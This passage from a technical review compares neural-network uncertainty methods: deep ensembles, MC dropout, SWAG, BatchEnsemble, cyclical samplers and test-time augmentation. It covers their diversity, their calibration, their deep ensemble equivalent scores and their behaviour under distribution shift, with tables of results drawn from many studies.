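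Jordahn and colleagues found that these gains depend on the size of the ensemble. Ranked by log-likelihood on ordinary test data, SWAG around each of two networks had an average rank of 1.7, compared with 4.1 for a plain deep ensemble. With five networks the ranks were 2.4 and 2.7, and with 20 they were 3.1 and 2.2. Even in large ensembles, local sampling did slightly better on unfamiliar data, but this often came with worse performance on ordinary data. MC dropout followed the same pattern on the image datasets. Local sampling therefore seems most useful to someone who can train only a few networks.

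### Reaching several basins in one run

Some methods try to make a single run visit several basins. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, used the learning rate cycles of snapshot ensembles to sample from the Bayesian posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods draw samples by a random walk that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its probability. In the simplest version for neural networks, each step is

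θ ← θ − α∇U(θ) + √(2α) ε

where θ is the network's weights, α is the step size, U is the negative log of the posterior estimated from a random batch of data, and ε is random noise. The steps must be small for the samples to be accurate, but a walk with small steps tends to stay in one basin.

Zhang and colleagues therefore start each cycle with large steps and no added noise, which moves the weights to a new region. Later in the cycle, when the steps are small, they add the noise and save several networks. On CIFAR-100, the 12 networks from four cycles formed four clusters in weight space, and the test error rose sharply along the straight line between networks from neighbouring cycles. Networks from a run without cycles formed a single cluster, and the error did not rise sharply between them.

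This is good evidence that the cycles reached different basins. Accuracy gives indirect evidence that the predictions differed too. The individual networks were less accurate than those from a run without cycles, but their average was more accurate, so they must have made partly different errors.

On CIFAR-100, the error was 22.98% with ordinary training, 20.81% with a snapshot ensemble and 20.50% with the best cyclical sampler. Running four cyclical samplers from separate starting weights reduced the error to 19.19% but took four times as much training.

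Fort and colleagues then compared the predictions directly, using the code that Zhang and colleagues published. They ran three cycles of 50 epochs from each of several random starting points. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks from different cycles of the same run were significantly less diverse than networks from separate runs. Fort and colleagues thought the cyclical method did well in absolute terms, but suggested that the shared starting weights limited its diversity.

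Better samplers may narrow this gap. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) compares ten networks from a standard sampler with ten from a modified one that moves further between samples. The modified sampler's predictions were more diverse, about as diverse as those from full Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is far too slow for most uses. Its individual networks had worse log-likelihoods, but their averaged predictions did better than the standard sampler's.

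### MC dropout on a larger network

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (January 2026) gives a JSD for MC dropout on unfamiliar images, which Fort and colleagues did not. Zamyatin and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and repeated everything with five random seeds. Their deep ensemble had four networks, and MC dropout used four passes at a dropout rate of 0.1. The corrupted images are from CIFAR-10-C at its highest intensity. AUROC measures how well the method separates SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images, and ECE is the calibration error.

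| Test data | Measure | Single network | MC dropout | Deep ensemble | BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 94.1% | 93.6% | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ECE | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10 | JSD | – | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.002 |
| Corrupted | Accuracy | 55.8% | 57.8% | 57.5% | 54.7% |
| Corrupted | ECE | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.206 | 0.308 |
| Corrupted | JSD | – | 0.088 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
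| SVHN | AUROC | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.924 | 0.888 |
| SVHN | JSD | – | 0.122 | 0.277 | 0.010 |

MC dropout's members clearly differed. Their JSD was 59% of the deep ensemble's on ordinary test images, 50% on corrupted images and 44% on house numbers. MC dropout's JSD increased on unfamiliar images, as it should, but less than the ensemble's.

MC dropout achieved about half of the ensemble's improvement in calibration on ordinary images and about 60% on corrupted ones, where it was also as accurate as the ensemble. But it detected house numbers no better than a single network did. Gillis and Trappenberg, by contrast, rate MC dropout's detection of unfamiliar inputs as clearly better than a single network's, though worse than an ensemble's. Zamyatin and colleagues used the highest class probability in the averaged prediction as the detection score, so the AUROC does not measure how well the JSD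 would have detected the house numbers.

Running more than four passes of MC dropout would not close the gap. When members differ only slightly, the expected JSD of M members is about (M − 1)/M of the value for infinitely many. Four passes therefore give about three quarters of that value, and unlimited passes would raise MC dropout's JSD on SVHN from 0.122 to only about 0.16, compared with 0.277 for four separate networks.

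The main weakness of this comparison is that Zamyatin and colleagues used dropout only at prediction time. Part of the spread may therefore come from masks damaging a network that was not trained with dropout, and it is hard to say whether the usual method, which also uses dropout in training, would give a higher or lower JSD.

The JSD figures are also not directly comparable with those of Fort and colleagues. Zamyatin and colleagues average over the members, as in the standard definition, but the formula printed by Fort and colleagues sums over them. If Fort and colleagues computed it as printed, their 0.384 for five separate networks corresponds to an average of 0.077, far below the 0.277 that Zamyatin and colleagues found for four. The networks also differed greatly in accuracy, with MediumCNN at 71% and ResNet-18 at 94%. Comparisons between methods within each paper are safer, because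 a constant factor doesn't affect them.

### BatchEnsemble and a conflict in the evidence

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, introduced the method in the last column of the table. In each layer, member i uses the weights

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ)

where W is the shared matrix, rᵢ and sᵢ are the member's two vectors, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. This restricts how the members can differ. If we divide one member's matrix by another's, entry by entry, every row of the result must be a multiple of every other row. The ratios could be (1, 2) in the first row and (3, 6) in the second, for example, but not (1, 2) and (3, 4). The restriction applies to the weights, however, and does not prove that the predictions must be similar.

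Zamyatin and colleagues found that the predictions were almost identical, with a JSD of at most 0.010. They found the same in a small network trained on handwritten digits, whose four members had a cosine similarity of about 1 and hardly ever disagreed, even on pictures of clothing. BatchEnsemble also saved little training time because every member processed every training example. Training ResNet-18 took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for a single network.

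Wen and colleagues had obtained much better results. On CIFAR-100, a single network was 78.3% accurate, MC dropout 78.9%, BatchEnsemble 80.3% and a deep ensemble 81.0%. They also measured diversity on CIFAR-10, as disagreement divided by error rate. BatchEnsemble was more diverse than dropout but less diverse than separate networks. When trained on half of the data or less, it was about as diverse as separate networks.

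When Wen and colleagues cut the training data to a half and then to a fifth, dropout's score stayed the same, which they call a significant flaw. But the score measures disagreement relative to the error rate, which more than tripled between the full dataset and a fifth of it. The raw disagreement between the dropout masks' predictions therefore also more than tripled, in proportion to the errors. Wen and colleagues also applied dropout only near the end of the network, which may have limited the diversity of its predictions.

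Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) published a second positive result for BatchEnsemble in the same month as the negative one. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, they tested small networks on tables of data and on time series. For the time series, they built BatchEnsemble into a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary of it. BatchEnsemble gave the most accurate forecasts and the best log-likelihood on both series, monthly electricity production in the United States and daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne. The deep ensemble was close behind in accuracy.

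Blørstad and colleagues measured the spread between members only on the tabular data, so these results don't show that the recurrent network's members were diverse. The researchers raise the possibility that sharing weights simply made training more stable.

Zamyatin and colleagues point out that Wen and colleagues used larger networks and trained them for longer, which may explain the conflict. Blørstad and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across an image, make it harder for BatchEnsemble's members to diverge, but they admit this doesn't explain the result on handwritten digits.

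The starting values of the vectors rᵢ and sᵢ may also matter. Wen and colleagues and Blørstad and colleagues set each entry to 1 or −1 at random, so the weights of any two members start with a cosine similarity close to 0. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the entries from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, which gives a starting similarity of about 0.64. None of the three papers tests whether the starting values account for the difference.

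The tabular results of Blørstad and colleagues also show that MC dropout can have a larger spread than a deep ensemble and still be less informative. For regression, they measured epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the members' mean predictions. They created a distribution shift by leaving extreme values of two important features out of the training data. On California house prices, the results were:

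| Method | Epistemic variance, familiar data | Epistemic variance, shifted data | Prediction error, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.013 | 0.176 | about 0.54 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.001 | 0.386 | about 0.18 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.001 | 0.073 | about 0.18 |

On familiar data, all three methods had a prediction error of about 0.1, but MC dropout's variance was 13 times the deep ensemble's. On shifted data, MC dropout's errors were three times as large as the ensemble's, but its variance was less than half as large. The ensemble's variance rose much more sharply outside the training data, which made it a clearer sign that an input was unfamiliar.

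One method seems to get fully diverse ensemble members from a single network. Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, trained a network to classify several unrelated images at once, with a separate output for each. Features of one image don't help to classify another, so training splits the network into nearly separate parts. At prediction time, the user feeds the same image into every input and averages the outputs from a single pass.

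On CIFAR-10, the outputs of Havasi and colleagues' network were as diverse as the predictions of separately trained networks. BatchEnsemble's members were less diverse, and the output layers of an ordinary network with several of them made nearly identical predictions. The network's capacity limits Havasi and colleagues' method. As they added outputs, each had a smaller part of the network to use, and its individual accuracy slowly fell.

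## How many independently trained networks is a cheap ensemble worth?

Differences between members are useful only if they improve the predictions. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) measures this improvement with the deep ensemble equivalent score. A method's score is the number of separately trained networks in the smallest deep ensemble that does at least as well on test data. If averaging 100 dropout passes is as good as averaging two separate networks, MC dropout with 100 passes has a score of 2.

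For a method that averages k samples, the definition is

score(k) = the smallest l ≥ 1 for which CLL(deep ensemble of l networks) ≥ CLL(method with k samples)

where CLL is the calibrated log-likelihood, the log-likelihood after temperature scaling. Ashukha and colleagues interpolate between ensemble sizes, so a score of 1.5 means halfway between one network and two. To get a reliable scale, they trained 128 networks for each of four designs on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which makes 1,024 networks, and another 50 on ImageNet.

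### Why they compare at the best temperature

Temperature scaling divides a network's raw class scores by a number T, which changes its confidence but not its predicted classes. Suppose a network gives its predicted class a probability of 99% in a two-class problem but is right only 90% of the time. Its negative log-likelihood is 0.47. A second method that makes the same predictions with 95% confidence gets a better value, 0.35, only because it is less overconfident. Its confidence doesn't separate right predictions from wrong ones any better. Temperature scaling removes the difference. With T = 2.1, the first network's confidence falls to 90% and its negative log-likelihood to 0.33, which the second method also reaches at its own best temperature.

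Averaging over dropout masks also tends to lower confidence, which temperature scaling can do by adjusting a single number. A comparison without temperature scaling can therefore overstate the benefit of MC dropout. Ashukha and colleagues found that scaling made the differences between ordinary networks and Bayesian methods, including dropout and SWAG, much smaller. After scaling, a single ordinary residual network matched dropout and two other Bayesian methods in most cases.

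Scaling can also reverse a ranking. On ImageNet, giving each member of a deep ensemble a different random crop of the image improved accuracy but worsened the log-likelihood. After scaling, a large ensemble with random crops had the better log-likelihood too.

Ashukha and colleagues split the test set in half, chose the temperature T on one half and measured the log-likelihood on the other, then swapped the halves. They repeated this for five random splits and averaged the results. This left more images for training than a separate validation set would have.

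### The scores

The table gives the scores with 100 samples, or 50 on ImageNet. The cyclical sampler, from Zhang and colleagues, alternates large and small steps to visit several basins.

| Data and network | MC dropout | SWAG | Fast geometric ensemble | Cyclical sampler | Snapshot ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 33.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | – | 2.0 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 32.6 |
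| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | – | 2.7 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 17.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 1.4 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 28.2 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | – | 3.6 | 4.7 | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | – | 3.8 | 4.8 | 13.3 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 1.5 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 18.8 | 20.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | – | – | 1.5 | – | 4.2 |

MC dropout was always worth fewer than two networks. On VGG-16 it had no measurable benefit over a single ordinary network, which also scored 1.0 or 1.1. The VGG-16 score measures only what averaging over masks adds, because Ashukha and colleagues trained every VGG-16 network with dropout, including the single networks and the members of the deep ensembles. However, they used only two dropout layers, near the end of the network, because adding any more made VGG-16 worse.

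SWAG and fast geometric ensembles, which sample near one solution, were worth between two and ten networks on the CIFAR datasets. Their scores levelled off as samples were added, while those of snapshot ensembles and the cyclical sampler mostly kept rising. Ashukha and colleagues attribute the difference to snapshot ensembles and the cyclical sampler reaching several basins. With only ten samples, the methods were much closer together, with SWAG scoring between 1.5 and 4.2 and snapshot ensembles between 1.9 and 5.4.

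The score of 100 for snapshots of the Wide ResNet may be too high. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the separate networks were not trained for long enough, which would make the deep ensemble too easy to match.

Each extra network in a deep ensemble adds less than the one before, so a method equivalent to only a few networks can still provide a large share of the available gain. On CIFAR-100 with the Wide ResNet, the negative calibrated log-likelihood was 0.797 for a single network and 0.595 for ten. MC dropout reached 0.751, which is 23% of the ten-network gain, while SWAG reached 0.614, or 91%. A user who cares only about log-likelihood on images similar to the training data would lose little by choosing SWAG in this case.

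This result does not show that SWAG's samples were nearly as diverse as separate networks, because the comparison left out plain SWA, which may provide much of the same gain with one network. In Maddox and colleagues' experiments on the same task, SWA with temperature scaling nearly matched SWAG.

Test-time augmentation is a stronger example. It runs one trained network on several randomly cropped and flipped copies of an image and averages the predictions. On ImageNet, a single network with 50 such copies had a negative calibrated log-likelihood of 0.805, the same as ten separate networks that each received the standard crop. Its error was also close, at 21.1% compared with 20.9%. A method can therefore have an equivalent score of ten without combining networks that learned different things from the training data.

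Test-time augmentation helped less on the small CIFAR images, which leave less room for cropping, but it still improved a single Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 0.797 to 0.738 with 100 augmented copies of each image. MC dropout with 100 masks improved it less. Combining augmentation with MC dropout gave 0.723.

### What the scores leave out

The equivalent score doesn't include training time, which varies greatly between these methods. Ashukha and colleagues used 40 epochs for each snapshot, so 100 snapshots took 4,000 epochs, enough to train 13 separate residual networks at 300 epochs each. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-110 snapshots were worth about 33 separate networks, well above those 13. On CIFAR-100 they were worth only about six, so training separate networks would have been better.

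Fast geometric ensembling needed far less training. For VGG-16, it took 160 epochs of ordinary training plus 100 cycles of two epochs, a total of 360, compared with 400 for a single network. The resulting ensemble performed as well as nearly six independently trained networks on both CIFAR datasets, but each prediction took 100 passes instead of six. On average, methods that collect networks during training matched deep ensembles on CIFAR with between a half and a fifth as many epochs, but used up to 25 times as much computation per prediction. A poor choice of learning rate or cycle length could remove the saving in training entirely.

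The score also covers only test images that resemble the training images. On such images, the calibrated log-likelihood had a correlation of more than 0.95 with accuracy, so the score adds little information about uncertainty beyond accuracy. We can't infer from it whether a method's members will disagree on an unfamiliar image.

### Under distribution shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) published the best-known early comparison on shifted data, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, which covers images, text and online advertising data. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images at five levels of intensity each. They compared single networks, temperature scaling, MC dropout, deep ensembles of ten networks and several variational methods, which learn a distribution over the weights during training. They did not test SWAG.

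Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the corruption increased. The methods had similar calibration errors on mildly corrupted images, but on heavily corrupted ones the deep ensembles were the most accurate and clearly better calibrated. Five networks provided most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in the single and dropout networks did not help at medium or high corruption, so the ensemble's advantage probably did not come from its larger total size.

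Temperature-scaled networks were well calibrated on mildly corrupted images, but their calibration became much worse as the corruption increased. MC dropout and deep ensembles tended to do better. This qualifies the results on familiar images, where temperature scaling removed most of dropout's advantage. A fixed temperature lowers confidence by the same rule on every image, while averaging over dropout masks can lower it more on images where the masks give different predictions.

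The January 2026 measurements by Zamyatin and colleagues show the same order on heavily corrupted images, where MC dropout was better calibrated than a single network but worse than a deep ensemble. But the order varies by dataset. Ovadia and colleagues found that a variational method did best by a wide margin on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, although it was the least accurate on unmodified ones.

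Self-driving cars face a more practical kind of shift. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2020), trained networks only on computer-generated street scenes and tested them on real ones. In one task, depth completion, the network receives a photograph and laser distance measurements for about 4% of the pixels, and predicts the distance at every pixel. They trained on 18,930 synthetic examples and tested on 1,000 real ones. In the other task, the network assigns each pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road or car, with 2,975 synthetic images for training and 500 real ones for testing.

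They measured how well ranking pixels by uncertainty matched ranking them by error. If the two rankings match well, discarding the most uncertain pixels first should reduce the error on the remaining pixels almost as fast as discarding those with the largest errors first. They also measured calibration, and repeated each experiment several times with up to 32 ensemble members for depth and 16 for street scenes.

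On depth completion, deep ensembles ordered the pixels better than MC dropout at every number of members. Adding members improved the ensembles' calibration but steadily worsened that of MC dropout. On street scenes, both methods improved with more members, though the ensembles generally did so faster. The ensembles went from clearly overconfident to slightly underconfident, whereas MC dropout stopped improving while still somewhat overconfident.

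MC dropout has more settings that could affect these results. Gustafsson and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.5 at a few places in the middle or later part of each network. They acknowledge that careful tuning might close the gap on individual tasks, but see it as an advantage that ensembles don't need such tuning.

In a more recent materials science study, *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing*, Willow, Park and colleagues (2025) tested SWAG under shift. They trained networks on 48,000 arrangements of atoms in liquid boron nitride to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. At test time, they also gave the networks 5,000 arrangements from solid phases, which were not in the training data. The table gives the AUROC for telling solid from liquid by the predicted uncertainty, and the energy error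 on liquid arrangements relative to a single network's.

| Method | AUROC | Relative energy error, liquid |
|---|---|---|
| Single network that predicts its own variance | 0.54 | 1.0 |
| SWAG | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| Last-layer method | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Variational method (IVON) | 1.00 | 4.9 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 1.00 | 0.7 |

SWAG was well calibrated on the liquid but severely overconfident on the solids. Willow and colleagues call its detection of the solids reasonable, which is hard to accept when they call the single network's score of 0.54 no better than chance. Ten separate networks detected the solids perfectly.

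IVON also detected the solids, and it trains only one network, learning a Gaussian over the weights during training. SWAG's failure to detect them is therefore not due to its single training run. But IVON's energy errors on the liquid were about five times those of a single network, so it would be a poor substitute for the ensemble's predictions.

### Predicting several inputs together

All the scores so far are computed on each input separately. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, argue that decisions often depend on joint predictions, which give probabilities for the labels of several inputs together.

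They illustrate this with two coins. One is fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. For a single flip, the right prediction is 50% heads for both coins. For two flips of the fair coin, each of the four possible sequences has a probability of 25%. For two flips of the other coin, two heads and two tails each have a probability of 50%, and the mixed sequences have a probability of zero.

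The difference matters to someone who wants as many heads as possible in 100 flips. Always flipping the fair coin gives 50 on average. Flipping the unknown coin once, then keeping it if it lands heads and switching to the fair coin if it lands tails, gives about 75. Predictions for single flips can't lead to this better plan, because they are the same for both coins.

An ensemble makes a joint prediction by multiplying the probabilities within each member before averaging over the members:

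P(y₁, …, yₖ) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y₁ | x₁) × … × pₘ(yₖ | xₖ)

With MC dropout, this means keeping the same mask for all k inputs. Suppose one of two members gives the first class a probability of 0.9 on each of two inputs and the other gives it 0.1. The joint probability that both inputs belong to the first class is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. If both members gave 0.5 on each input, the average probability for each input would still be 0.5, but the joint probability would be 0.25. Joint predictions therefore depend on how the members differ, as the JSD does, but unlike the JSD they can be scored against the true labels.

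Osband and colleagues generated random two-class problems with two input variables and used small random networks to set the true class probabilities. The training sets had between 1 and 1,000 examples. They tuned every method on these problems and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its predictions from the true probabilities, so lower is better.

| Method | Accuracy | Divergence, one input | Divergence, ten inputs together |
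|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| MC dropout | 79.3% | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Deep ensemble with random prior functions | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

On single inputs, the methods were nearly indistinguishable. On ten inputs together, MC dropout and the ordinary deep ensemble both remained close to the single network. Different initial weights did not produce enough useful variety on these problems, and plots showed that the ensemble's members had similar class boundaries.

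Adding a fixed random function to each member, as Osband proposed in 2018, reduced the ten-input divergence by about a quarter. This version had an advantage because its random functions came from the same distribution as the true functions. A user with real data wouldn't know that distribution. Markov chain Monte Carlo did best but took orders of magnitude more compute.

Osband and colleagues reduced the weight decay as the training set grew, so a fixed weight decay doesn't explain MC dropout's poor result. They also tuned the dropout rate, the width and the number of layers. They did not test SWAG.

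To test whether joint predictions matter in practice, they used these methods to choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards. They left out Markov chain Monte Carlo because it was too slow. They ran each method for 50,000 actions using Thompson sampling, which bases each action on one sampled member. The total loss compared with always choosing the best action correlated strongly with the joint score but not significantly with the single-input score. A method's deep ensemble equivalent is based on single inputs, so it is a poor guide to how well the method would explore.

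These were small artificial problems, and the networks had the same design as those that generated the data. Changing the activation function or width of the generating networks left the joint results much the same. Osband and colleagues report that later work found similar results on standard datasets.

### When the training set is small

The image benchmarks have tens of thousands of training examples or more. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (April 2026) compares six methods on five regression datasets, using 30 to 500 training examples. For each training set size, the researchers drew 50 random training sets and retrained every method on each. Their main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the observed value. Lower scores are better, and the score for a prediction with no spread equals its absolute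 error.

The 50 results give an estimate of the probability that MC dropout's average score is better than the deep ensemble's. This probability is near 1 when the results favour dropout and near 0 when they favour the ensemble.

| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
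| Concrete strength | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

MC dropout did better on the robot arm dataset but worse on yachts, and on energy efficiency the ranking depended on whether there were 100 or 200 training examples. No training-set size gave a reliable answer on all five datasets. The ranking of dropout and Bayes by Backprop, a variational method, also varied. Bayes by Backprop did worse on the artificial data but better on concrete strength with 100 or more examples.

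Dropout's wins are surprising given its low equivalent scores on images, and they may have little to do with the spread of predictions across masks. The single networks in this study were overconfident. With 500 examples from the robot arm, their 90% prediction intervals contained only 20% of the true values. The deep ensemble's intervals contained 69%, and MC dropout's contained 85%. Dropout also reduces overfitting during training, which would help most when data are scarce. The study doesn't compare MC dropout with an ensemble whose members also trained with dropout, which would separate the two effects.

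SWAG did very badly on the smallest sets. It often failed to converge with 30 examples and failed less often with 50, in 2% to 14% of attempts depending on the dataset. The published scores leave out the failed runs, which favors SWAG. Even so, its average score on the artificial data with 30 examples was 1.40 (lower is better), compared with 0.31 for a single network and 0.24 for MC dropout. With 200 examples it scored 0.19, better than the single network's 0.25. On the energy efficiency data, it was still much worse than a single network at 200 examples, scoring 0.35 compared with 0.14.

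The ranking of the methods also depends on the score. When the researchers used a score for prediction intervals instead, the median rank correlation with the original ranking was about 0.58 with 30 examples and 0.75 with 500.

Even a clear difference in averages may not appear in a single experiment. On the artificial data with 50 examples, MC dropout was almost certainly better on average, with a score of 0.192 compared with 0.206. But scores varied so much between training sets that dropout would have only a 72% chance of scoring better in a single comparison on a new training set.

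## Does an ensemble need diverse predictions to perform well?

Averaging identical networks achieves nothing, so an ensemble needs some diversity. Whether more diversity would help is less clear, because whatever makes the members differ can also make them worse. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, gave an exact formula for this tradeoff when the error is the squared difference from the correct value:

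ensemble error = average member error − average squared deviation of the members from the ensemble mean

The last term is the ensemble's diversity. The table works out the formula for two members when the correct value is 1.

| Members' predictions | Average member error | Diversity | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1.4 and 1.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 and 1.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
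| 0.6 and 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

If the true value is 1.0, predictions of 0.6 and 1.4 have errors that cancel when averaged. Two predictions of 1.4 are just as accurate individually, but averaging them doesn't reduce the error. Predictions of 0.2 and 1.8 have four times the diversity (measured as variance) of 0.6 and 1.4, but also four times the average squared error, so the ensemble is no better. Predictions of 0.6 and 2.0 have about three times the diversity of 0.6 and 1.4, but they average to 1.3, so the ensemble is worse.

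Krogh and Vedelsby wanted networks that disagree as much as possible without becoming less accurate, so they withheld different training examples from each of five networks. On a simple function with 200 examples, withholding 40 from each network gave the same ensemble error as withholding none. In other experiments, the error sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, proved similar formulas for many other losses, including the log-likelihood loss used to train classifiers. They conclude that diversity should be balanced against the members' errors rather than maximised. No such formula exists for the plain error rate, but Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, proved that voting reduces it substantially when the members' disagreement rate is high relative to their error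 rate. They also found that ensembling helps much less for models that fit their training data exactly, as many modern neural networks do, than for models that do not, such as decision trees.

### Can one larger network do the same?

Abe and colleagues accept that diversity is why an ensemble outperforms its members. In 2022 they tested the stronger claims that diversity makes ensembles more uncertain on unfamiliar data and that it makes them more robust to distribution shift than an equally good single network.

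They used 137 existing networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. They also built deep ensembles from ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five separately trained networks of each design. The unfamiliar images showed the same classes as the training images but came from other collections or had added noise, blur or fog.

To test the first claim, they measured uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. Like entropy, this splits into two parts:

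ensemble uncertainty = variance between members + average member uncertainty

For the earlier pair of members at 0.9 and 0.1, the total of 0.50 splits into a variance of 0.32 and an average member uncertainty of 0.18.

The variance was higher on unfamiliar images, as other researchers had found, but the individual members were also less certain on those images. Abe and colleagues therefore compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members were equally uncertain on average. The variance was then almost the same for both. Most differences were a few percent or not statistically significant, though a few networks showed larger ones on some corrupted images. A Gaussian process, by contrast, had much higher variance on unfamiliar inputs even after the equivalent control.

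In these tests, disagreement between members added little information beyond the members' own uncertainty. Every image belonged to a class in the training data, so the tests don't show whether members disagree more about objects from new classes.

Abe and colleagues then compared an ensemble of four 18-layer residual networks with one network of the same depth and four times the width. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs. They also improved on a single small network for largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as between two ensembles or two single networks of similar quality. However, the wide network has more weights than the ensemble, because making every layer four times as wide multiplies the number of weights between layers by about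 16, while four networks have only four times as many weights as one.

The second claim concerns effective robustness. A network's accuracy on familiar images usually predicts its accuracy on shifted ones, and a network is effectively robust if it does better on the shifted images than this relationship predicts. Deep ensembles and ensembles that mixed several network designs both followed the same relationship as single networks for error rate, log-likelihood and Brier score. In expected calibration error, ensembles had some advantage on CIFAR-10.1 but mostly overlapped with single networks on the other pairs of datasets.

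In an appendix, Abe and colleagues also tested MC dropout and the multiple-input networks of Havasi and colleagues. These followed the same relationship, so MC dropout's accuracy on shifted images was about what you would expect from its accuracy on familiar ones. This part of the evidence is thin, with only three MC dropout models on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. Abe and colleagues write in the main text that BatchEnsemble gave the same result, but the appendix's model counts include no BatchEnsemble models.

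These results are compatible with the clear advantage of deep ensembles that Ovadia and colleagues found on corrupted images, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ovadia and colleagues compared an ensemble with networks like its members, while Abe and colleagues compared it with single networks that were as good as the ensemble on familiar data. Such a network may be hard to find, and Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a given network.

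### Training for more diversity

If diversity were the main thing ensembles lacked, training the members to differ should help. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on 574 ensembles, using four ways of rewarding or penalising diversity during training. One of them minimises

ensemble loss + (1 + γ) × (average member loss − ensemble loss)

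The difference in the second bracket measures diversity. With γ = 0, the expression reduces to the average member loss, the loss used in ordinary training. A negative γ rewards diversity and a positive one penalises it.

The effect depended on the size of the networks. Rewarding diversity improved accuracy in 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, such as an 8-layer residual network. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, such as an 18-layer residual network, it reduced accuracy in 61% and made no significant difference in another 29%. Penalising diversity hurt 56% of the small-network ensembles it was tried on, but 74% of the large-network ones did as well or better with the penalty. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three networks was 71.5% accurate with ordinary training, 70.2% with a strong reward for diversity and 71.4% with a slight penalty.

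Abe and colleagues attribute this to large classifiers already being confident and correct on most inputs. If two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.99, they can differ much only if one becomes less confident. Lowering one to 0.70 reduces the average to 0.845, and the other can't rise enough to offset the drop because a probability can't exceed 1. Rewarding diversity can do harm because it changes many predictions that would otherwise have been correct, not just those on inputs the ensemble gets wrong.

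In regression, one ensemble member can predict too high and another too low, so averaging can cancel their errors. For example, if the true value is 1, predictions of 0.6 and 1.4 average to the correct answer. This suggests that ensembles of large regression networks could benefit from training that rewards diverse predictions.

Mixing network designs has fewer drawbacks as a way to add diversity, since each member can train normally. Abe and colleagues formed over 1,000 ensembles of four networks with similar individual performance. When members were equally good, mixed ensembles generally performed slightly better. But the best ensembles overall consisted of the best individual networks, which made very similar predictions. Among random forests, by contrast, the most diverse forest performed best.

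### Theory of ensembles of large models

Theoretical work on this question mostly uses random-feature models. These are networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights stay at their random starting values, so training fits only the output weights. Such a model is overparameterised if it has more features than training examples, which lets it fit the examples exactly.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved that an infinite ensemble of such models makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model when trained without a penalty on the weights. With a small penalty, the predictions remain close.

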